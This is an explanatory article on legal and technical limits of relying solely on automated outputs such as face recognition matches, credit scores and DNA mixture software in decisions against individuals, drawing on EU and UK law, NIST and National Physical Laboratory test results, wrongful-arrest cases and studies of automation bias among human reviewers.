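# Sole Reliance on Automated Output in Decisions Against Individuals

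## What does it mean to rely solely on an automated output?

Sole reliance on automated output means acting against a person solely because of what software returned. For example, a benefits office might stop a payment because a program flagged the claimant, a bank might refuse a loan because of a credit score, or police might arrest a man because face recognition software matched his photograph to a picture of an offender. The *automated output* is what the system returns before anyone acts on it, such as a match, score, flag, or measurement.

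The European Union's 1995 data protection directive restricted decisions made by a machine alone, but the rule remained a "dead letter", according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lawyers sometimes call the Kafka provision, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In the United States, the public has learned about the subject mostly through wrongful arrests. By June 2026, over a dozen such arrests in recent years had been linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

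A complaint that a decision relied "solely" on an automated output can mean either that no person really decided or that a person did decide, but on too little evidence.

### A still from a bank camera

Suppose someone cashes a forged cheque and a camera records their face. A police analyst submits a still from the footage to face recognition software, which compares it with every photograph in a database of driving licences (a *one-to-many search*). The software returns a *candidate list*, a ranked list of the most similar faces, each with a score. The top entry is Daniel Marsh. A detective asks a judge for a warrant to arrest him, a prosecutor charges him, and a court convicts him.

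| Who | What they decide | What they may know beyond the match |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether to pass on a name | The quality of the still and the other candidates |
| Detective | Whether to seek a warrant | The bank's records, the teller's account, and whatever inquiries about Marsh turn up |
| Judge | Whether the facts justify an arrest | What the detective wrote in the sworn application |
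| Prosecutor | Whether to charge | The police file, and anything Marsh has said since his arrest |
| Trial court | Whether Marsh is guilty | The evidence that both sides bring |

Any of these people could stop the case, but they may all have no evidence against Marsh except the match. By the time the file reaches the prosecutor, it holds a search result, a sworn application, a warrant signed by a judge and an arrest report. The last three may rest entirely on the search result, even though the four documents together look like a good deal of evidence.

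The judge is in an especially weak position because the detective chooses what goes into the application. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Dillon, alleges that a detective left out most of the evidence that pointed away from him. According to the complaint, the image was poor, and licence-plate readers had not placed Dillon's vehicles in the county around the relevant days. The suspect was also supposedly a regular at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, while Dillon lived in Fort Myers. These are one side's allegations, but if they are right, the judge could not have known that she should use her power to refuse the warrant.

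### Output, recommendation and decision

The candidate list is an output. It becomes a recommendation when somebody, or the software's interface, presents it as a proposal to investigate Daniel Marsh. A decision settles what happens to him. The clearest examples in the invented case are the warrant, the charge and the verdict.

The line between an automated output and a decision is not always firm. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after "consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. On this view, a till that rejects a type of payment card makes no decision of its own, because a human set the rule beforehand, but a lettings platform does make one when it blocks a lease after weighing a tenant's payment behaviour and landlord ratings.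 A face match involves analysis and influences what police do, so it might also count as a decision under this definition.

Courts have also faced the question of whether an automated output can itself be a decision. In the Dutch litigation over SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, the claimants argued that submitting a risk report about someone was already a decision. The court agreed that a report affected people significantly, but found that it had no legal effect and declined to rule on whether it met the GDPR's definition, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. This makes sense, because if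 detectives always seek a warrant for whoever ranks first on a list, the ranking in practice determines who faces one.

Most of the rules apply only to decisions with serious enough consequences. An *adverse legal effect* is a change for the worse in a person's legal position, such as an arrest, a fine or a refused benefit. The phrase comes from Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police data. The equivalent rule in the GDPR covers any legal effect, good or bad, and both laws also cover decisions that significantly affect someone in other ways. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017), issued by the EU's national regulators, counts closer surveillance by the authorities as an adverse effect and being turned away from a flight because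 of a blacklist as a significant one. Marsh's place on the candidate list does not alter his legal position. But if police begin to watch him because of it, the rule would apply under the Working Party's reading, well before anyone drafts a warrant.

### Four situations

**No human acts at all.** Suppose the search system is connected to Marsh's bank, and his account is frozen automatically as soon as the system returns his name. People built the system and somebody uploaded the still, but the ICO counts neither as involvement in the decision. The system was designed long before Marsh's case arose, and uploading the still leaves the outcome to the system.

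**A human signs without examining.** In this case, the system fills in a form and an officer signs it along with thirty others in one morning. Regulators treat this as if no human were involved. The Dutch data protection authority, in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), repeats the EU position that an organisation cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". For police data in Britain, the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), in a version fully in force since February 2026, classes any decision taken without "meaningful human involvement" as solely automated.

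*Meaningful human involvement* is review by someone who actually considers the case and has the authority, competence and information to change the result. The ICO adds that the review must happen before the decision takes effect on the person, and that occasional spot checks are not enough because no one reviews the remaining decisions. A right to human review afterwards is a separate safeguard. It may get Marsh's account unfrozen, but it does not change how the decision to freeze it was made.

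A signature doesn't show an outsider whether the person who signed considered the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is almost impossible to prove externally that a human actually made a decision. The ICO tells organisations to record how the person took part. This helps, but an officer who signs forms without reading them could presumably complete that record without reviewing the case.

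The phrases human *in* the loop and human *on* the loop also cause confusion because people use them loosely. Baum and Laux distinguish them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its result by default but the person can step in to prevent or change it. The judge in Marsh's case is in the loop because no warrant exists until she signs. A supervisor who watches match alerts go out to patrol cars and can cancel one is on the loop. An auditor who reviews last month's searches is on the loop in a weaker sense, because the auditor can improve later searches but is too late to help Marsh.

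On this account, a person is in the loop whenever their sign-off is required, even if they give it mechanically, so having a person in the loop is a poor guarantee of protection. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than someone who must sign off on every decision and approves them all.

**A human examines only the output.** The detective sets the still beside Marsh's licence photograph and spends an hour comparing the hairline, ears and jaw. She is trained and free to drop the case, and she concludes that this is the same man. A human clearly took part in this decision. Yet the only thing connecting Marsh to the bank is his resemblance to the person in the still, and the software picked him out of the whole database for that resemblance. If he is merely a lookalike, a careful human comparison can go wrong for the same reason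 the search did.

A real case in Kentucky closely resembles the invented one. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The suit is at an early stage and the allegations are unproven. The judge's objection is to the lack of corroboration, so it would apply even if the detective had studied the match for a week.

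**A human has independent evidence.** Marsh's fingerprint is on the cheque, or his phone was at the branch that afternoon, or the money turned up in his account. This is *corroboration*: evidence that supports the conclusion and does not derive from the output. The fingerprint counts even though the police looked for it only because the search gave them Marsh's name. A useful test is whether the new evidence would probably still point to Marsh if the match were wrong. A fingerprint comparison would probably clear him in that case.

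It is harder to say whether an eyewitness identification counts as a second source. Suppose the detective puts Marsh's photograph in a line-up and the teller picks him. The software chose Marsh because he looks like the person the teller saw, so the teller might well pick him even if he is innocent. The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* recounts how Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a faulty match followed by a photo line-up. In its brief in her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search result is "inherently suggestive". The ACLU is an advocate in that case, but its reasoning does not depend on taking a side.

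A decision can also rely solely on an automated output when the person making it has independent evidence but gives it no weight. In September 2023, facial recognition at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger carried several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph, which were better evidence of his identity than the match. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer, Richard Jager, trusted the match instead, arrested Killinger and speculated that he had accomplices at the motor vehicle department.

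The automatic freeze and the unread form are faults in how a decision is made, and a reviewer who does the job properly can correct them. The detective who spent an hour with the two photographs may have followed a faultless procedure, but she lacks proof, so a second or third reviewer of the same pictures adds little. Conversely, a program could weigh a fingerprint, phone records and a match and issue a warrant by itself, with ample evidence but no human decision.

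### Three bodies of law

Data protection law deals mainly with decisions in which no human takes part, or in which one does so only in name. The GDPR covers bodies such as banks, employers and benefits offices, and the Law Enforcement Directive covers police and prosecutors in criminal matters. Much of this protection no longer applies once a person actually makes the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* points out that most automated systems in practice supplement human judgement, and so appear to escape the GDPR's prohibition.

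The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, and on the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. For high-risk systems, the Act requires *human oversight*, meaning the system must be designed and used so that people can understand, override and stop it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider and a deployer can both meet their oversight duties and the result can still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, because those duties concern how they set up oversight, not what the officer did with Marsh's form.

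Criminal procedure and the law of evidence determine how much proof is required. The standard rises from grounds for an arrest (in the United States, probable cause) to proof beyond reasonable doubt at trial, and the accused gains chances to test the evidence along the way. The detective with her two photographs could comply fully with data protection law and still be refused a warrant.

### Why limit reliance on machines?

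Error is the most familiar reason. The Article 29 Working Party defended human intervention partly because automated decisions may suffer from "errors or bias" that the person affected cannot decipher. But people make errors too. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that, for this reason, the EU's data protection board does not regard a human in the loop as a sufficient safeguard in police face recognition. The EDPS (2025), the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, likewise considers that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. If software came to make fewer mistakes than officers do, the argument from error would therefore favour more automation.

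According to the argument from dignity, a state that locks someone up owes him the attention of a person who can grasp what that means. The state fails him if it treats him purely as an instance of a pattern, even when the pattern is right, so the argument does not depend on error rates. A critic can answer that Marsh would rather be spared a wrongful arrest than have a person consider his case and wrongly arrest him. The dignity argument also does not support the officer with thirty forms, who pays Marsh no attention either.

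Human review also gives people a chance to be heard. Marsh may have been at work in another city, and a similarity score doesn't take that into account. The Working Party valued human intervention because it lets people contest the result and add information. It required the reviewer to have the power to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

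Finally, people want someone to hold responsible. A court can question a detective under oath and order her to pay damages. But the human may be there mainly to take the blame, and the EDPS warns against adding a person to "deflect accountability" for the system's decisions. When lawyers questioned Jager in January 2026, he took full responsibility for Killinger's arrest and testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that this one had none. Yet he had phoned his sergeant that night, and the sergeant had told him to make the arrest. His department also had no policy on face recognition. A judge has since allowed Killinger to sue the city as well, over how it trained officers.

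## How reliable is an algorithmic identification?

An officer who has to weigh a face match against a driving licence, as the officer in Killinger's case did, needs some idea of how often such matches are wrong. Developers and police usually quote how often their software finds someone who is in the database, and with good photographs that figure is now close to 100%. It is of little use to Daniel Marsh, because the man who cashed the cheque may have no photograph in the database. In that case, the relevant figure is how often the software returns a name anyway.

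### How a face search works

The software first finds the face in the still and lines it up in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a *template*, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network so that photographs of the same person give similar templates and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The system compares the new template with the stored template of every licence photograph and computes a *similarity score* for each pair. The photographs with the highest scores go on the candidate list. The operator can also set a *threshold*, a minimum score below which the software leaves entries out.

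A score of 0.92 beside Marsh's name would not mean a 92% chance that he is the man in the still. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, runs large public tests of face recognition. According to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), similarity scores cannot be read as probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale. In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST's Patrick Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon from about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 scored the pair at 6803.72, and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 scored the same pair at 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was too weak to count as a match.

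In another of Grother's examples, a search returns eight faces with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016, and the top one is the right person. A threshold of 3.0 reduces the list to that one face. If the right person's photograph had not been in the database, the search with the threshold would correctly have returned nothing, while the search without it would have returned a list headed by a stranger who scored 2.998. A search with no threshold always returns someone, because some face in the database is always the most similar to the still, however poor the resemblance.

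NIST considers searches without a threshold suitable for police investigations because a human reviewer judges the candidates. Only the reviewer can then conclude that none of them is the right person.

The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but causes the software to miss more of the people who are in the database.

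### What a reported match is worth

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 300 of them. The software finds him in 90% of those, for 270 correct matches. In the other 730 searches, he is absent or the software misses him, and it returns a wrong match at the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are correct |
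|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 270 | about 1 | 99.7% |
| 5% | 270 | about 37 | 88% |
| Top candidate always returned | 270 | 730 | 27% |

If police arrested everyone the software named, about one arrest in 370 would be of the wrong person at the lowest rate, and about one in eight at 5%. If the software always returned its top candidate, nearly three in four people arrested would be innocent, even though the software is equally good at finding culprits in all three rows.

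The example assumes that each search returns at most one name and that the hit rate stays at 90%. In reality, lowering the threshold raises the hit rate, but that helps very little here. Software that always returned a name would be right only 30% of the time, even if it never missed anyone.

The 30% matters more, and police rarely know the true figure. Suppose a travelling gang from another state is cashing the cheques, and the culprit is in the local licence database in only 5% of searches. With a false positive rate of 5%, there would be 45 correct matches and about 48 wrong ones. The software and its settings haven't changed, but a match is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right. At a rate of 0.1%, about 98% of matches would still be correct, so a strict threshold helps considerably when police don't know whether the culprit is in the database.

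### The newest NIST results

In NIST's one-to-many test, developers submit algorithms and NIST runs them on photographs it keeps private. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), one of the larger vendors, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in every type of mugshot search, including NIST's largest, against 12 million identities. In the visa and border test, it made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. A detective can't learn from a ranking or a relative improvement how often the product errs. For scale, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put the miss rate of an NEC algorithm at 0.15%, at a fixed false positive rate.

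Grother said in June 2026 that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and any problems with its quality are limited. He demonstrated this on himself by adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. Other photographs of him returned the portrait in first place with a high score, even one in which he had turned his head 90 degrees. A few photographs remained difficult, and with one of them the portrait did not appear in the top 50.

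This is impressive, but it concerns someone known to be in the gallery. A detective with a still from a bank camera can't check whether the man is in the gallery without already knowing who he is.

The photographs in these tests are also better than most of what police have. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but police still often work with images of people who weren't posing, such as a man filmed cashing a forged cheque.

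### Poor images and large databases

A blurred or tiny face can cause a false match, which could harm Marsh, as well as a miss, which would harm only the investigation. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face that received a high score against a different person. He advises keeping such images away from the neural network, because it can behave abnormally on input outside the range it was built for. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold that works well on mugshots may therefore be too low for a bank camera.

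A larger database makes a false match more likely because each entry is another chance for one. If the person is not in the database, the algorithm must give every entry a low score to avoid a false match. Suppose that in this case each comparison has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A search of 1,000 photographs would then return a wrong match 0.1% of the time, a search of one million 63% of the time, and a search of 12 million almost always. Developers and operators can compensate by raising the threshold, but the algorithm will then miss more true matches.

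Large databases also contain more relatives. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, according to Grother, and identical twins typically score high enough to pass as the same person. If one twin cashed the cheque and only the other has a driving licence, the search may well return the wrong twin with a high score.

### Differences between groups

False matches are more common for some demographic groups than for others. In its 2025 test of demographic differences, NIST searched about 728,000 border photographs using about 858,000 photographs of visa quality. With one algorithm, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. NIST notes that rates depend partly on how many people from each group are in the gallery, but there were 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which can account for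 only a small part of the gap. The differences also vary greatly between products. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women.

An operator can't easily fix this by setting a different threshold for each group. NIST notes that a system normally can't adjust to the person in the photograph, so it applies one threshold to everybody.

The most useful test of a system that police actually use comes from Britain. Police there search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind those searches, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, for its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and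 extras with some police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. The volunteers' pictures were generally sharp and well posed.

With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had left out of the database. At a threshold of 0.9, none of these searches returned a match, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.8, it found 99.0% of them and returned a false match in 2.7% of searches for absent people. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised the share found only slightly, to 99.8%, but increased the false match rate to 32.6%.

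| Group | Found at threshold 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

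At 0.8, the high rate for Black people comes almost entirely from women. If the culprit is in the database 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, about 81% of matches from searches for Black women would be correct at this threshold, compared with 99.8% for White women. The sample included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for White people.

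The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Its summary doesn't include the threshold, but in the laboratory's results only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower find that many people. At those thresholds, the false positive rate was at least 2.7% on a test database about a hundred times smaller than the real one. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk of a false match, that rate would rise above 90% on the full database. That estimate is surely too high, because false matches cluster on people who have many lookalikes and because the real database has a different ethnic mix. The test doesn't establish how often a real search for someone who isn't in the database returns a stranger, but the rate seems likely to be well above 2.7%.

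A false match harms the person in the database who resembles the unknown person in the still. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if police searched for people from each group in proportion to that group's arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, though they account for about 1% of arrests of people in the three ethnic groups. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests. The test database held equal numbers of each group, which makes these shares higher than they would be in a real search. The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the mix of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does.

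Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the current version of Cognitec's software was 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have made matching more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic differences. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the same collection of photographs to test an Idemia algorithm for the Home Office's new matching service.

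The Home Office had the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024, but ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A stricter search does give investigators fewer leads, so the complaint is understandable, but many of the leads it removes are innocent people.

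### DNA mixtures and the likelihood ratio

Testers can check the results of a face search because they know who is in each photograph. Software that interprets DNA mixtures is harder to check, because its output is a number for the strength of the evidence and there is no correct number to compare it with.

A DNA profile records which variants, called *alleles*, a person has at a set of locations in the genome. People normally have at most two at each location, one from each parent. If several people have touched an object, their alleles appear together as peaks on a chart, and the laboratory has to work out which belong to whom. If one of them left only a few cells, some of that person's peaks may be missing, and stray peaks may appear. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele test many possible combinations of profiles and assign each a weight based on how well it explains the peaks.

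The result is a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is under two competing hypotheses:

LR = Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)

Here E is the DNA evidence. H₁ might be that the sample contains DNA from the suspect and one unknown person, and H₂ that it contains DNA from two unknown people. A ratio above 1 supports H₁ and a ratio below 1 supports H₂.

Suppose the forged cheque carries a DNA mixture, and the program reports a likelihood ratio of one million for Marsh. Suppose also that about a million other people could have left the DNA, that none of them is related to Marsh, and that before the test he was no more likely than anyone else to be the source. The odds on Marsh then began at one to a million. To update them, we multiply by the likelihood ratio:

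1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1

There is now a 50% chance that the DNA is his. The test has raised that chance enormously, but from a very low starting point.

A prosecutor might instead tell the jury that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the DNA came from someone else. This is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the probability of the evidence if Marsh is not the source with the probability that he is not the source, given the evidence. NIST's review of the field, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer et al., 2024), illustrates the mistake by pointing out that a cow almost certainly has four legs, but a four-legged animal may well be a horse. A detective makes the same mistake if she takes a false positive rate of 5% to mean a 5% chance that a match is wrong, when in the earlier example that chance was 12%.

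Other evidence changes the starting odds, so corroboration is valuable even when the ratio is huge. If bank records show that only about a hundred other people could have handled the cheque, the same DNA result makes the odds 10,000 to one that Marsh is the source.

The ratio also depends on which alternative the analyst chooses. In a textbook example that Butler and colleagues reproduce, a single set of peaks from two tested locations gave a ratio of 4,143 when the analyst assumed that the victim's DNA was present. Without that assumption, it was 2,895 or 1,144, depending on how the calculation allowed for shared ancestry. When the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother, it was 8. None of these ratios is a mistake, because each was calculated under different assumptions.

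The ratio also doesn't show how or when the DNA got there. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce similar ratios, even though the bloodstain may be far more incriminating. Marsh might have handled the cheque innocently, or someone else's hand might have transferred his DNA to it.

### Two programs, one sample

In October 2011, a 12-year-old boy was strangled in his home in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former partner of the boy's mother who had briefly lived with the family. The judge's ruling, *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016), describes the DNA evidence. Police took dozens of samples, and the laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare except a mixture from under the boy's fingernails, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

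The State Police laboratory had the data run through TrueAllele, which gave an inconclusive result. After Hillary's indictment in 2014, the laboratory sent its data at the prosecution's request to an institute that used STRmix. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA* reports that John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, ran the analysis and found an association with Hillary. Only STRmix linked him to the sample, though TrueAllele's inconclusive result did not exclude him.

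STRmix needs settings that reflect how a particular laboratory's equipment behaves. Laboratories normally find these through *internal validation*, testing the program on samples from known contributors. The State Police had not done this for STRmix. Buckleton took values from other sources and told the court that he relied on the "forgiveness of the system" for small inaccuracies. He set the rate of stray peaks to zero, and Catena noted that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton acknowledged that this was not best practice.

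Catena accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable, but excluded the result because the laboratory had not validated the program on its own data. This seems right to me even if one trusts STRmix, because a good record elsewhere does not show that the program works with improvised settings.

Cybergenetics, which makes STRmix's competitor TrueAllele, blamed another setting. Analysts choose a minimum height below which they treat a peak as noise. According to the company's Mark Perlin, Buckleton set it at 50 units and so discarded peaks between 30 and 50 that might have helped Hillary. Perlin argued that at 30 units, a validated setting, STRmix would also have excluded Hillary. Perlin has a commercial interest in the dispute, but if he is right, the disagreement came from a choice a person made before the program ran.

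Later comparisons suggest that disagreements large enough to matter are uncommon but do occur. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Greenspoon and colleagues ran STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mixtures of two to four people and compared 152 pairs of results. The two ratios were within a factor of 100 in 52% of the comparisons and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. Most of these gaps would not have changed the conclusion, since ratios of a trillion and a billion both strongly support the same person's presence. In 9% of comparisons, however, the difference was large enough to matter. For one four-person mixture containing a small amount of degraded DNA, STRmix gave a ratio above one million in favour of a person's presence, while TrueAllele gave a ratio below one in ten million.

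Results vary less when laboratories use the same program in the same way. In another 2024 study that Butler and colleagues discuss, three laboratories ran identical files from 265 mixtures through the same software, and over 92% of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. This agreement doesn't show that the ratios are accurate, because a flaw in the program's model could affect all three laboratories' results.

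### What the validation evidence supports

Butler and colleagues originally set out to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is, but concluded that they could not give a general answer for likelihood ratios, partly because no sample has a single true ratio. Researchers can still test whether a program separates contributors from non-contributors, and whether it gives non-contributors large ratios as rarely as it should. If the model is right, someone whose DNA is not in a mixture should reach a ratio of one million at most once in a million comparisons. The three-laboratory study included 56,857 comparisons with non-contributors in each laboratory, which is useful for checking smaller ratios but too few to check a one-in-a-million claim directly.

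Butler and colleagues found 72 published studies of such programs and 20 summaries of laboratories' internal validation, but the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge how reliable the methods are. Some laboratories offered to show the NIST team their data privately. The team declined, reasoning that the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

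Butler and colleagues still consider this kind of software the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, and it uses more of the information in a sample than older methods did. They advise asking whether a laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as the one in the case. Routine proficiency tests don't show this, because they mostly use DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of material. An analyst could pass them every year without ever interpreting a sample like the one from under the boy's fingernails.

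## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Most rules that require a human in an automated decision are based on the assumption that the person will catch the machine's errors, as is NIST's acceptance of police searches without a threshold. Researchers have tested this assumption on recruiters, loan officers, military cadets, passport staff and forensic examiners. Many accepted the machine's errors, and some also overruled it when it was right. The groups that did much better were mostly trained people with plenty of time.

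### Recruiters and loan officers

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict from people's characteristics who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

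The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well someone they had chosen performed. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair software's grades, and a third saw the generic software's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not prevent discrimination. People who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the generic software, which strongly favoured men. Yet even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair version no more often than the generic one, and most would have earned more by always following either version.

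Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Their results seem to show some of both, since people often overrode the software but were still influenced by its preference for men. An agency that counts overrides to prove its staff are paying attention could therefore be badly misled.

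In interviews afterwards, participants complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the software's, and asked for guidance on when to override it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on how well they perform and where they may be biased.

### How strong is automation bias?

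Whether reviewers catch errors depends a lot on how much effort checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them about matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Some of the findings of bias may therefore come from participants who just wanted to finish. This is reassuring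 about a detective with one serious case, but less so about an officer who signs thirty forms in a morning, because he has the same reason to hurry as the Mechanical Turk workers even though he is an expert.

Judges sometimes depart from algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their departures are not always improvements. In sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would deviate from the algorithm. Another study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

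Training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task in May 2025. Each cadet made an initial identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 similar members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment earlier. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. It could also arise because West Point selects its students, or because people who expect to command soldiers have unusual reasons to take such a task seriously.

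The same paper cites research that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the earlier example with a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one match in 370 was wrong. A reviewer could confirm hundreds of correct matches before seeing a false one, and by then she may have stopped checking carefully.

### Choosing a face from a candidate list

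*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on candidate lists like the one on which the detective finds Daniel Marsh's name. The study used Australian passport photographs and an older version of the Cognitec software that British police use. For each photograph, the software searched more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the person being searched for. The other half contained only lookalikes. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the person or say that the person wasn't there.

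Twenty-four passport officers, who check such lists in their daily work, gave the right answer 48.1% of the time, and untrained people did so 47.6% of the time. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraudsters. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They missed as many true matches as the other groups, but they made the mistake that would harm Marsh, picking the wrong face, much less often.

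Years in the job made no difference to accuracy, but individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues conclude that agencies should choose their reviewers by testing them. They add that powerful software makes the reviewer's task harder because it fills the list with the closest lookalikes from a very large database.

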